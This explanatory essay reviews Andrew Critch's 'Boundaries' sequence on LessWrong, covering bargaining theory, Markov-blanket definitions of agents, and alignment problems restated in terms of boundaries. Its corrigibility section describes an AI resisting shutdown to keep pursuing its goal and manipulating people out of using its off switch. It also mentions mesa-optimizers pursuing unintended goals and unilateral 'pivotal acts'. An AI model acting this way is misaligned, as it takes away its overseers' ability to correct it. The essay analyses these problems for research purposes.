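# Andrew Critch's «Boundaries» Sequence: Agent Boundaries as a Missing Concept in Utility Theory

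## What Critch says bargaining theory leaves out

Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher, uses "boundary" to mean the layer that approximately separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border. He thinks this concept is missing from utility theory and bargaining theory, which economists and AI researchers use to describe agents with goals, and that it would help people who work on the dangers of advanced AI think more clearly.

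Critch earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, and is a research scientist at its Center for Human-Compatible AI. In 2022 he published the idea in four posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI safety. Part 1 appeared in July, Part 2 in August, Part 3a in October and Part 3b in December. On his index page, *«Boundaries» Sequence*, he planned to start with an idea missing from the foundations of game theory, then discuss problems he saw in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), gaps in approaches to AI alignment, and finally existential risk.

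### Utility and the disagreement point

A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that a person prefers outcomes with higher numbers and gambles with higher averages. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions has such a function. This function isn't unique. If x is a person's utility, ax + b describes the same choices for any positive a and any b, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. So the zero point is arbitrary, and we can't compare one person's gain with another's from the numbers alone.

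Game theorists use such utilities to try to predict what several people will do. They usually look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. When the same people meet repeatedly, each can punish today's bad behaviour tomorrow, so many arrangements become self-sustaining, including an even split, a lopsided one, and taking turns. The theorems that establish this are called folk theorems. Critch (2022) starts from them in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, because with so many equilibria, knowing the players' utilities is little help in predicting what they will do or advising them.

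Bargaining theorists try to single out one arrangement, and the best-known rule for doing so is John Nash's. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), Nash considered two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. He set both people's utility to zero for the outcome in which they do not cooperate. That pair of payoffs is the disagreement point, d = (d₁, d₂), and each person's part of it is their fallback. Nash's solution is the available bargain that maximizes the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Adding a constant to either person's utility doesn't change the solution, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Multiplying either person's utility by a positive constant doesn't change it either, because this scales every product by the same factor.

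Nash derived the product rule from three conditions. The solution must not leave both people worse off than they could be, it must treat them equally if their positions are symmetrical, and it must stay the same if bargains they would not have chosen are removed. In his proof, Nash rescaled the utilities so that the bargain with the largest product sits at (1, 1). Since the two people can mix bargains by lottery, no bargain can then lie beyond the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. He then drew a square around all the bargains, symmetrical between the two people, with one side on that line. Within the square, the first two conditions allow only (1, 1), and by the third condition (1, 1) must also be the solution for the original set.

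Suppose two people can split 10 units of money, and each values every unit equally. If both get nothing without an agreement, the product of their gains is u₁(10 − u₁), which is largest at 5, so they take 5 each. Now suppose the first person can do 4 units of damage to the second if the talks fail, at no cost to themselves. The disagreement point becomes (0, −4), the product becomes u₁(14 − u₁), and the split is 7 and 3. Being able to do the damage gets the first person two units that would have gone to the second, even though the two reach an agreement and no damage is done.

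In general, the first person's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2, so each unit of harm they can credibly threaten raises their share by half a unit. The threat would still raise their share if they would lose something by carrying it out, provided they would lose less than 4. If the second person could threaten the same harm in return, the two threats would cancel and the split would go back to 5 and 5.

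### Critch's argument

Nash's rule and its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, both need a constant disagreement point. Critch objects that this point is seldom constant in real life. Unless something protects it from the negotiation, what happens to people after a failed negotiation depends on what they did during it. If someone makes an unacceptable threat in a business meeting, for example, the other side may have them arrested, whereas otherwise both would have gone home.

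For many people that protection is their home. Norms against threatening people, or against meddling in what they do in private, keep the home safe to return to. This simplifies bargaining elsewhere, because everyone knows they can go home and do their own thing instead. Skins can protect bodies, and borders can protect states, in the same way. Critch concludes that finding the disagreement point requires looking for the protections that existed before the talks began. In the example above, a wall that kept out the 4 units of damage would restore the even split.

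He proposes three tests, to be tried in order:

1. Does a physical boundary already separate each party from the other or from its environment, and is it strong? If so, both can disengage and use their resources inside it.
2. If not, does a social convention already protect the boundary?
3. If not, would the parties have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, that is, before they knew which position each would occupy?

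His examples of boundaries include cell membranes, skin, a fence around a family's yard, a firewall around a computer network, a lasting separation between two social groups, and national borders. He stresses that a boundary is something that exists in the world, not just any rule or constraint, and that its existence isn't wholly a matter of the living system's own opinion. Norms are ways of maintaining boundaries. For example, a man who asks his boss's permission before hugging her is following a protocol for crossing the boundary of her personal space. Boundaries can also hold back information, as when someone keeps violent thoughts about a friend to himself, which keeps the friend from feeling threatened.

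Critch writes about "living systems" rather than "agents" to include a person who isn't pursuing any particular goal, or a country whose government is at odds with itself. He observes that wars are nearly always about the violation of an existing boundary and where the new ones will lie. He sees human extinction through AI as a similar question of whether the boundaries around human bodies, minds and territories will survive.

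The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit commented under the post that Critch had overlooked a good deal of academic work on the idea, including work by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues on active inference, research on autopoiesis (how living things keep producing themselves), and various papers inspired by biology. Kulveit agreed that the idea was less common in economics and game theory. Critch accepted the references and replied that he had meant only those utility-based fields. That is a fair reply, but it means his claim to novelty depends on what bargaining theorists have and haven't done.

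### What the theory already had

Nash recognized the problem on the first page of his 1950 paper, where he limited himself to cases in which neither person can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This very nearly describes two people with perfect boundaries. Critch's argument can therefore be read as explaining what in the physical and social world makes Nash's simplifying assumption true when it holds.

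*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) then extended the theory to situations with threats. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011), a short survey, describes the method. Each player first chooses a threat, the two threats determine the disagreement point, and the product rule then gives the division. Both players know this in advance and choose their threats with the final bargain in mind. The resulting payoffs are unique. The theory therefore does have a way to select a disagreement point. For the two people with 10 units, it selects (0, −4), which gives a split of 7 and 3. Critch cites the 1953 paper as an admission that fallbacks vary, but he does not discuss Nash's solution in that paper.

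A weakness of that answer is that a person might not want to carry out a threat that would also hurt them once the talks have failed. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce moved the problem to repeated games with contracts and found that enforcing threats is much less problematic there than in Nash's one-off setting.

When two players can also pay each other, Kalai and Kalai (2013) report in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, all the major solutions with variable threats coincide. They call this shared solution the "coco" value, short for cooperative-competitive. To find it, they split a game with payoffs A and B into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive (A + B)/2, so their interests are identical. In the competitive part, they receive (A − B)/2 and (B − A)/2, so their interests are exactly opposed. The coco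 value adds the best result of the cooperative part to the value of the competitive part.

Their example is a pair of hot-dog sellers choosing between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first makes $3 per customer and the second $1, and they share the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without cooperating, both go to the beach and earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport. The cooperative part of the game is worth $340 to each, and the competitive part is worth $100 to the first seller and −$100 to the second, so their totals are $440 and $240. To reach these totals, the first seller has the beach alone, earns $600 and pays the second $160 to stay away.

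Critch knew of the coco value but set it aside because it assumes transferable utility, which he thought raised the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, answered that no such comparison is needed, because money is enough as long as the sums are small enough for utility to be roughly linear in them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, replied that the sums are not small in the games that matter most, such as when superintelligences decide how to use the resources of the universe. Wentworth guessed that the method would still work if utility were only a smooth function of money, and Kokotajlo said he hoped it would not.

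Wentworth is right about small stakes, but nobody in the thread tested his guess about large ones. The exchange matters less for Critch's argument than it seems to, because Nash's 1953 method handles threats between two players without side payments. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of players that accounts for their ability to threaten one another.

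### A gap, or a norm against threats?

These solutions all reward the ability to do harm. The LessWrong writer Diffractor makes this complaint about the coco value in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*. A player who gains an option that they don't care about, but that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid, can demand $500 for not using it. Everyone then has a reason to invent nastier weapons, if only to negotiate with. Diffractor blames the axiom that an extra option never makes a player worse off, which is one of those behind the coco value, and proposes dropping it. An extra option can hurt a player in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and one who can't swerve does better than one who can.

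Diffractor instead uses a fallback that each side would actually want to play if the talks failed, given what the other was doing. (Technically, this is a correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared random signal.) One commenter objected that a player who can commit in advance might sensibly commit to driving straight on, which would make the threat real. Diffractor also concedes that there are usually many such fallbacks and no principled way to choose among them.

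Critch's idea would be useful here. "Each withdraws behind their own boundary" is a single fallback that the parties can often identify without first agreeing on what is fair. It also draws on facts that the usual description of a game omits. Suppose that one farmer threatens to stop selling water to a neighbour, another threatens to poison a neighbour's well, and either act would reduce the neighbour's payoff by 4 units. The payoffs, and therefore the coco value, can be identical in the two cases. Most people would still regard only the poisoning as a reason to reject the fallback, because only the poisoning crosses the neighbour's boundary.

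Whether a boundary adds to bargaining theory or adds a norm depends on which of Critch's tests it passes. If a wall makes the damage impossible, a game theorist would leave that action out of the game, and the existing theory gives 5 and 5. An established convention adds more, because players can use it to select one of the many equilibria of a repeated game. The appeal to a veil of ignorance adds a norm, a rule that nobody has adopted and that the stronger party has reason to refuse once it knows it is stronger.

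Even behind the veil, the rule does not follow automatically. Someone with an equal chance of being either person in the example expects (7 + 3)/2 = 5 units if the rules allow threats, and 5 units if they forbid them. With linear utilities, that person is indifferent. They would prefer to forbid threats if talks sometimes fail. If talks fail with probability p, and the first person then does the damage where threats are allowed, the expected payoff is 5 − 7p with threats and 5 − 5p without them. Risk aversion, or the resources needed to prepare threats, would also favour forbidding them. Critch's third test therefore needs some premise about waste or risk, and he does not supply one.

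The parties may also disagree about which boundaries count. Two states that both claim a province cannot settle their disagreement point by each withdrawing behind its own border, because they disagree about where the border is. Critch remarks that wars are largely about where the new boundaries will lie, which suggests that the hardest conflicts are of this sort. The farmer's case is also less clear if the neighbour has an old right to the water.

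Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, suggested under Critch's post that there may be a series of boundaries. The parties first bargain within the most comfortable ones. If that fails, the conflict escalates and they bargain again behind tighter ones, perhaps repeating this until they can no longer judge how good or bad the outcomes are. This is a plausible account of disputes between states, and it means Critch doesn't have to name a single decisive boundary. But parties who expect a next stage will bargain with it in mind. If the second person in the example expects failure at the first stage to expose them to the 4 units of damage, they will settle for 3 at the first stage.

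## The definition of a boundary as a directed Markov blanket

Two parties can withdraw behind their boundaries only if they can tell where the boundaries are. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, tries to define a boundary using only probability and causation, so that an outsider could locate one without asking what anybody wants. He calls it an approximate directed Markov blanket. A Markov blanket, a term from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a set of variables that, once known, makes the variables inside it independent of those outside. For example, if we knew a person's present state of mind and everything now reaching their senses, learning more about the outside world wouldn't help us predict their next thought.

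Critch defines a living system as a part of the world with such a boundary around an interior, which he calls the viscera. Some features of the boundary carry influence outward and others carry it inward. The boundary and the viscera together make decisions that maintain this structure.

### Four parts and four missing arrows

Critch models the world as a Markov chain, a process in which the past affects the future only through the present. Wₜ is the complete state of the world at time t, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. The transition function and a starting distribution together determine a probability distribution φ over entire histories. Critch knowingly leaves out relativity and quantum mechanics, but he doesn't expect this omission to make the concept of a boundary useless.

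He then splits the state of the world into four parts:

- V, the viscera;
- A, the active boundary, which the viscera mainly control (actions);
- P, the passive boundary, which the environment mainly controls (perceptions);
- E, the environment.

The four must account for everything in the world without counting anything twice, but they need not be separate regions of space.

If the boundary is perfect, the next V and A depend only on the current V, A and P, while the next P and E depend only on the current A, P and E. So there are no causal arrows from E to V or A, or from V to P or E. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023), a plain-language version of Critch's post, gives the example of shining a light at someone. The light acts on their eyes, which act on their brain. In the other direction, others learn what someone thinks from their words and actions, not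 by reading their mind.

Real boundaries leak. As Lakin notes, viruses get in whether or not we want them to, and brain waves spread into the surroundings. Critch measures the leaks with conditional mutual information. I(X; Y | Z) is the number of bits that Y tells us about X if we already know Z. He defines

Infil = Aggₜ I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfil = Aggₜ I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

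where Agg combines the values for all times, for example by taking their average or their maximum. Infiltration is what the environment tells us about the system's next interior state and action beyond what we could predict from the system itself. Exfiltration is the reverse.

Suppose that P and E are independent fair coin flips, and that the next interior bit normally copies P but copies E instead with probability ε. Someone who knows only P expects the next interior bit to differ from P with probability ε/2, because the leak has to happen and E has to differ from P. Their uncertainty is h(ε/2) bits, where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) is the binary entropy. Someone who also knows E is certain of the answer when E equals P, which is half the time, and otherwise has an uncertainty of h(ε). The infiltration is the difference:

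h(ε/2) − ½h(ε)

This is 0 bits at ε = 0, about 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.31 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 1. For small leaks it is close to ε/2.

### Decisions that keep the boundary in place

Critch defines a decision rule as any function that takes V, A and P and returns probabilities for the next V and A. The true probabilities may also depend on E, so a decision rule is usually slightly wrong. He calls the difference between the rule's probabilities and the true ones its description error. One way to measure it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average extra surprise, in bits, of someone who uses the rule to predict the system.

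If the error is zero at all times, the rule gives the right probabilities without using E. Knowing E then can't improve the prediction, so infiltration is zero. With the Kullback–Leibler measure, the average error at each step equals the infiltration at that step plus a penalty for any poor use of V, A and P, so it is never smaller than the infiltration. In the example, the best rule copies P with probability 1 − ε/2, and its error is h(ε/2) − ½h(ε).

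A low error doesn't mean that the system decides well. An animal that makes the same foolish choice every day is easy to describe.

The last part of the definition is circular, as Critch acknowledges. A rule fits a system over some period if its error stays small throughout, so what the system does now must not make the rule a bad description later. A cell that dissolved its own membrane would fail this condition, because its surroundings would then act directly on its interior. Critch includes the condition because systems whose decisions preserve them last longer and are therefore more common. He also defines a corresponding "situation rule" for the environment, which continues to fit only if the surroundings stay hospitable.

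The formulas also cover some nonliving things, such as stones. Weather affects the inside of a stone only through its surface, and the rule "stay much as you are" fits a stone very well. To exclude stones, Critch would have to restrict which functions count as decision rules, and he leaves open which ones should.

Living systems also open their boundaries on purpose. Critch imagines two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, that exchange DNA. Alex's decision rule leads Alex to open up, and Bailey's rule goes on operating and leads Bailey to open up as well. Something has crossed both boundaries, but because it happened in accordance with both rules, Critch doesn't count it as a violation. (He conjectures that respect for boundaries in this sense tends to emerge as a norm wherever living systems form colonies.)

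This means a violation and an infiltration are different things. It also creates a problem, because a rule with zero error requires zero infiltration, and DNA that entered Alex without passing through P would be infiltration. The natural fix is to count the opening as part of P while it is open. But then a parasite that used the right chemical signal to make Bailey open up would also be acting through P and following Bailey's rule, so the definition doesn't separate consent from successful trickery.

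### Information and harm

Lakin defines a boundary violation as infiltration across a human's Markov blanket. This definition is simpler than Critch's, but it gives strange results. Suppose that at some step a poison has a 0.001 probability of getting past someone's senses and killing them, and that nothing else leaks in. Because the poisoning either happens or doesn't, infiltration at that step is at most h(0.001), or about 0.011 bits. A harmless leak with ε = 0.1 scores more than four times as much. Taking the maximum over time doesn't help, since the figure for each step is already an average over histories. If the poisoning were certain, infiltration would be zero, because E would provide no further information.

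Measuring the description error only in the history where the poisoning happens would help somewhat. If a rule gave death a probability of 0.001, its error would be log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. But an equally unlikely and unannounced cure would produce the same error.

Dalcy, a LessWrong writer, similarly objected that infiltration depends on the choice of φ. Dalcy's example comes from Lenia, a simulated world in which stable patterns glide around, much like those in Conway's Game of Life. If φ covers only worlds that are empty except for one glider, many arbitrary ways of dividing up the world will have low infiltration. Adding bullets for the glider to survive would rule out most of these divisions, but then someone has to decide which dangers to include. Dalcy concluded that the definition should be based on the world's stable mechanisms and the effects of intervening on them.

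In the coin example, interventions do remove the problem. If E happens to be 1 in every history, infiltration is zero whatever ε is, but setting E to 0 would still change the next interior bit with probability ε.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) proves a strong version of Dalcy's point for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update by a fixed local rule. (The AI model Claude Opus 5.5 formulated the definitions and proved the results under Doubrovinski's direction.) Each cell holds two bits. Under one rule nothing ever changes, and under another the second bit of every cell moves one place to the right at each step. If all the second bits start at 0, the two rules produce identical runs. Suppose the first bits contain two copies of a pattern. Under the first rule the copies can't affect each other, but under the second, a disturbance to the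 second bits of one copy eventually reaches the other. No measure of information computed from the run alone can distinguish these cases.

Critch's measure could tell them apart only if φ included histories in which some second bits start at 1, which is the choice that worried Dalcy. Doubrovinski also proves that knowing which interventions make a difference isn't enough. A channel that preserves a pattern and one that reduces each cell to a single bit can respond to exactly the same interventions, so we also need to measure how much information gets through.

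### Friston's blankets

Karl Friston had already used Markov blankets to describe the boundaries of living things. In his theory, active inference, organisms perceive and act to minimise free energy, an upper bound on how surprising their sensations are under their model of the world. After finishing his second draft, Critch found a diagram nearly identical to his own in a 2022 textbook on active inference that Friston co-wrote.

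Critch nevertheless rejects free-energy minimisation for three reasons. Many organisms settle for good enough instead of optimising. Organisms can also bargain with one another to save energy for other goals, which he thinks the theory overlooks. And he thinks organisms exist because they tend to preserve themselves as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. The second reason is the weakest as he words it, because free energy here is a statistical quantity named by analogy with physics, not energy an animal can save. The third matters most for his purposes, because it implies that what others should respect is an organism's ability to keep making decisions.

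Critch's definition also differs technically from the usual blanket condition, which requires the inside and the outside to be independent at the same moment, given the blanket. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, point out that this condition is symmetrical, so it can't show which way influence runs. It also rules out memory, because an old memory that the agent isn't currently sensing or acting on would connect the inside with the outside without showing up in the blanket. Critch's formulas avoid both problems because they describe the next time step and condition on the current V.

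Rosas and colleagues built a directed alternative and proved that every division of a system into two parts has exactly one such blanket, up to relabelling. So finding one doesn't show that either part is an agent. Critch's measures have a similar weakness, since infiltration and exfiltration are both zero when V contains the entire world and E is empty. Requiring low leakage can rule out bad boundaries, but identifying the interesting ones takes a further criterion.

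In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues criticize Friston's work more generally. They distinguish "Pearl blankets", which are features of a scientist's model, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be real boundaries in the world, and argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't establish that Friston blankets exist. In a network of variables, the blanket depends on which variables we choose as internal, so we can't use it to determine which ones are internal.

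Their main example is Friston's 2013 simulation of a "primordial soup" of particles. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the interior and then traced the blanket around them, which looked like a cell membrane. But he counted only electrochemical influences between particles and did not justify ignoring the simulation's Newtonian forces. Since most interactions were short-range, it is unsurprising that the blanket surrounded the interior.

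This applies only partly to Critch. His variables describe the full state of the world rather than a simplified model, and given φ, how much a proposed division leaks is a matter of fact. But he gives no procedure for proposing a division.

### Garrabrant's frames and objections

Critch compares his definition to a Cartesian frame, an idea from the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant. A Cartesian frame describes the world as the joint result of an agent's choice and an environment's choice. Critch adds time and divides the agent into boundary and viscera.

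In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant uses "boundary" for a division of the objects in the world into inside and outside, and "frame" for a division of the possible states of the world into independent factors. Frames are more general, since we can draw a line around the atoms of an animal but not around a meme or an algorithm. Garrabrant expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful. Critch replied that he wanted "boundary" to cover both, because social boundaries are seldom easy to express in terms of particles. Garrabrant agreed, and said he had meant his terms only for that post.

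Garrabrant called Part 3a his favourite thing he had read on LessWrong in the past year, and said it had shown him how much the direction of influence matters. Under the post he also made three objections:

- The division of the boundary into A and P is unnatural, because both sides or neither may control some parts of it.
- Boundaries should be features of the world, not sets of physical nodes.
- The model shouldn't assume a single clock along which the system persists, since time and boundaries are both largely about what screens off what.

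Critch answered the first objection. His definition says only that one side *primarily* controls each part, and he proposed deciding which side with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Garrabrant admitted he had been responding to an older draft, but he still found a forced division too approximate. My own example is a handshake, where the pressure on each palm belongs equally to both people. A Shapley value near one half would show that the label was arbitrary, but someone would still have to assign it. Garrabrant said he mostly had no replacement to offer on nodes and time.

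### Following a moving agent

Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat that seemed to rule out defining boundaries as Markov blankets. The argument uses a model with a variable for each place at each time, and a grasshopper that jumps left or right depending on what it sees. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of these variables. A set that surrounds both landing places encloses a lot besides the grasshopper, and a set that surrounds only one may not contain the grasshopper. Finding out which way it jumped doesn't help, because whether a set is a blanket depends on the probabilities before we learn the values. We could use a model with one variable for "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but to define that variable we must already be able to locate the grasshopper.

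John Wentworth replied that this applies only to "structural" blankets, which consist of nodes in a given network. A blanket can be any random variable, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface wherever that surface is. Demski accepted this and marked the post "no longer endorsed". He later narrowed the retraction by adding "Unless they're non-causal" to the title. He argued that if we can define the blanket's variables freely, we may lose the network's causal structure, which Critch needs to tell inputs from outputs.

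Another commenter observed that Critch already defines the boundary as a function of the world's whole state, so it can follow the agent. That seems right. The grasshopper's position could even go into P, because both its jumps and the wind may change P without breaking Critch's rules. Demski's argument still shows that the function has to find the grasshopper. One suggestion in the thread was to require that interventions on the high-level variables match interventions on the underlying physics, which would restore the causal meaning.

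### Attempts to find boundaries in data

Gunnar Zarncke (2025), in *Unsupervised Agent Discovery*, tried to find agents in unlabelled data. He simulated several simple machines in a shared environment and recorded all their variables. His program discards inactive variables, groups the rest by mutual information, and tests whether each group has a blanket, allowing for a small leak. If the test fails, it tries again with fewer groups. It then sorts each group's variables into inputs, outputs and internal states.

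The program needed many samples even for simple machines, and tended to misclassify variables that rarely changed. It quickly merged agents that shared resources or otherwise interacted. It also merged agents that did exactly the same thing, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun. Zarncke came to see both results as sensible, but they are awkward for Critch, because neighbours who share resources are the ones who most need boundaries between them. An intervention, such as shading one panel, would immediately distinguish it from the others. Zarncke considered interventions promising but left them out, and he says the method can't yet find agents in real-world data.

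Beck and Ramstead (2025) present an algorithm for detecting moving boundaries in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*. It labels each observed element as internal, boundary or external, and the labels can change over time. An element can't go straight from internal to external, and the hidden variables for the inside and outside can influence each other only through those for the boundary. Beck and Ramstead ran the algorithm at least ten times on each problem and kept the solution that best explained the data.

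On a simulated burning fuse, the algorithm labelled the flame as the object and the front and back of the burning zone as its boundary, and followed them along the fuse. On a Newton's cradle with five balls, it usually labelled the moving balls as the object, but its second most common result was to label the stationary balls as a boundary between the two sides. An older method with fixed labels always picked the middle ball. In a simulated cell, the algorithm could use eleven objects and used five, one for a disordered state and two each for forms of the membrane and the nucleus.

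These results show that a blanket can follow something that moves and exchanges matter with its surroundings, but not that it finds living systems. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles two regions in turn, the algorithm labelled the point "object" in one region and "environment" in the other. Beck and Ramstead say that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026), which applies their algorithm to product design, notes that it finds whichever blanket the data best support, without guidance about what the blanket should mean or do.

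Doubrovinski proposes a test based on interventions, in which a region is autonomous if disturbances inside it carry forward in full to some later region, while disturbances in a surrounding collar barely reach that later region. For the rule he studies most closely, in which each cell adds up its four neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd, the test can't single out any region because every region of the same shape does equally well. He considers two ways of adding membranes, and neither works. If the membrane is an ordinary pattern of cells, a random disturbance almost always breaks it open. If the rule makes the membrane unchangeable, the enclosed region is disconnected from the rest, and no measure of information is needed to find it. He concludes that the test needs a membrane that repairs itself, which is close to Critch's requirement that a living system's decisions maintain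 its boundary. Nobody has built a cellular automaton in which the test provably picks out such regions and no others.

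## Norms and alignment problems restated as respect for boundaries

Although nobody has a reliable way of finding boundaries yet, Critch (2022) uses them in *«Boundaries», Part 3b* to restate eight open problems in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He avoids saying that humans *prefer* others to respect their boundaries, because he thinks boundaries are more basic than preferences. He argues that outsiders can often observe a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables", but can only infer a preference from what someone does.

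If Critch is right, treating alignment as respect for boundaries would help a good deal with AI. An AI system meant to give people what they want has to work out what that is, and it may guess wrong or find it easier to change what they want. If it were meant to stay out of people's bodies and minds instead, it would only need to know where those boundaries are.

One reader replied that preferences exist in the world like anything else and can even be openly visible, as when anyone can read a program's source code. The reader granted that human preferences usually aren't openly visible, and that if they are inside a boundary, the boundary will be easier to detect.

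That supports a weaker claim than Critch's. Anyone can see that a person has skin, but measuring how well a boundary holds is harder, because the formula for infiltration includes V, the state of the interior. To learn whether the environment affects someone's next thought other than through the senses, an observer needs a record of their present thoughts. A biologist can open a cell to examine its interior, but the better a human mind's boundary works, the less an outsider can see of its interior state, which must again be inferred from behaviour.

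### Would unlike systems respect boundaries?

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch conjectures that living systems in colonies come to respect one another's boundaries. He labels this speculation but thinks there is a theorem to prove. He reasons that very different minds could share the concepts of mutual information and causation, so they could agree more easily on a norm stated in those terms than on one that depends on a particular species' tastes. He calls respect for boundaries a "Schelling" concept, after the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied how people who can't communicate settle on the option that stands out.

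Critch's real-world comparison is the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research on human subjects. He regards the scientific establishment as a kind of superhuman intelligence, and the report as one of the most direct accounts of how such an intelligence should treat human beings. The report, which has legal force, requires scientists to respect people's autonomy, meaning their ability to make their own decisions. It illustrates the norm well, but it is weak evidence that very different systems would converge on that norm, because humans wrote the report to govern other humans.

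A follow-up by another writer, *Respect for Boundaries as non-arbirtrary coordination norms*, tries to fill in the argument with an example from poker. Some players "angle shoot" by pretending to call a bet without putting in the full amount, then watching how the others react. If the other players allow this, an honest player should leave for a table where it isn't allowed. Tables that protect their players' hidden thoughts will therefore win out. The writer compares this to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray.

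The argument only works for players who can leave. A commenter on one of Critch's later posts doubted that boundaries would mean much once AI can do every job, because people's boundaries hold in practice when those who break them face consequences. The folk theorems also count against the conjecture, since an arrangement in which one group enters another's homes at will can be as stable as mutual respect. It is also not enough that any mind could state the norm, because "the strongest takes everything" is easy to state too.

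### Jobs and pivotal acts

The second post in the sequence applies the idea to effective altruism. Critch describes a job as the affairs a person is responsible for observing and handling, so someone's jobs might include office manager, husband and neighbour. People think about many things outside their jobs but seldom act on them. Critch credits effective altruism with widening people's sense of their job, for example to include global poverty. He also thinks the movement was so good at breaking down boundaries that it broke down some its members needed, such as the one between work and private life, and that this may be why people burned out.

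Effective altruists usually choose causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. Critch suggests replacing "tractability" with "approachability", because anyone who wants to change a social system must first deal with its boundaries, whereas "tractable" brings to mind an illness to treat. He concedes that he has done little to work out what should change in practice.

Critch also interprets pivotal acts in terms of boundaries. A pivotal act is a drastic step that one person or institution would take alone to make the world safer, such as an AI company disabling all its rivals' computers. Such a plan crosses many boundaries, even if it turns out well. Critch prefers a "pivotal process", in which many institutions take part and none has full control, and he has found it easier to persuade people to join one. He thinks AI companies resist taking on the safety of the whole world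 partly because it would feel like overstepping.

Several readers were unconvinced. One reader said they could see that something might be wrong in each example without the concept, and wished Critch had traced a single example, such as work/life balance, all the way back to the game theory. The commenter Noosphere89 explained the companies' behavior more bluntly, saying that taking the danger seriously would kill their business models. Another reader agreed, and added that one can always redescribe a refusal to give up profit as a refusal to cross a boundary, but that doing so explains nothing further.

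Profit is the simpler explanation. If it were the only reason, universities and charities should be more willing than companies to take responsibility for the world's safety, whereas Critch's explanation implies that they would be reluctant too. Nobody in the thread tried to check whether they are.

### Corrigibility

An AI system is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. This is hard to achieve because a system can usually do more towards its goal if it keeps running, so it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to switch it off.

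Critch splits corrigibility into two demands. The first is that the AI must open its own boundary, so that people can shut it down, stop an action in advance or rewrite its code. The second, which Garrabrant suggested, is that the AI must respect the boundary around the people, by not tampering with what they see, do or think while they decide whether to correct it. On this view, an incorrigible AI defends its boundary too well, and a solution would specify how and when the AI should open that boundary.

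Critch pairs this with the reverse problem, that AI may change human preferences. Bayes' theorem is a rule for when to change beliefs, but there is no such rule for preferences. Critch thinks people pick up many of their preferences from those around them, and that this helps them cooperate. He hopes to learn when people should allow this influence by studying embryos, whose cells open and close small channels called gap junctions to their neighbours while building a body. He points to the biologist Michael Levin's work on how these channels let groups of cells make decisions together.

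The second demand is the more valuable half of the restatement, because an AI could leave its off switch alone and talk people out of using it. But Critch's measure of leakage wouldn't detect this. Words reach a person through the ears and eyes, which belong to the passive boundary, so a manipulative argument causes no more infiltration than an honest one. Telling the two arguments apart requires some account of what diminishes a person's autonomy.

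The first demand fits poorly with the definition of a living system, because such a system's decisions keep its decision rule in force, and a corrigible AI has to let others replace its rule. The AI's makers could write "let the right people rewrite me" into the rule, and a correction would then be a welcome boundary crossing, like the exchange between the paramecia. But getting a trained system to follow such a rule and recognise the right people is the original problem, so Critch describes corrigibility without showing how to achieve it.

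### Broken abstractions

Critch pictures machine learning as three nested loops. The innermost loop runs a trained model. The middle loop is training, which adjusts the model to score well on some objective. In the outermost loop, people try different objectives in search of one that captures what they want. Inner alignment fails if the model learns to pursue something other than the training objective, which can happen if it has become a "mesa-optimizer", a learned program that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Outer alignment fails if the objective doesn't capture what people want.

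In Critch's view, both failures happen because an inner loop breaks an abstraction on which the next loop out relies. An abstraction is a simplified picture of the world that still gives good predictions. Let Abstr be the function that turns a full state of the world, w, into a simplified one. T gives the probabilities of the world's next state, and T′ does the same within the picture. The picture is accurate if

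T′(Abstr(w)) ≈ Abstr(T(w))

Simplifying first and then predicting should give about the same answer as letting the world run and then simplifying.

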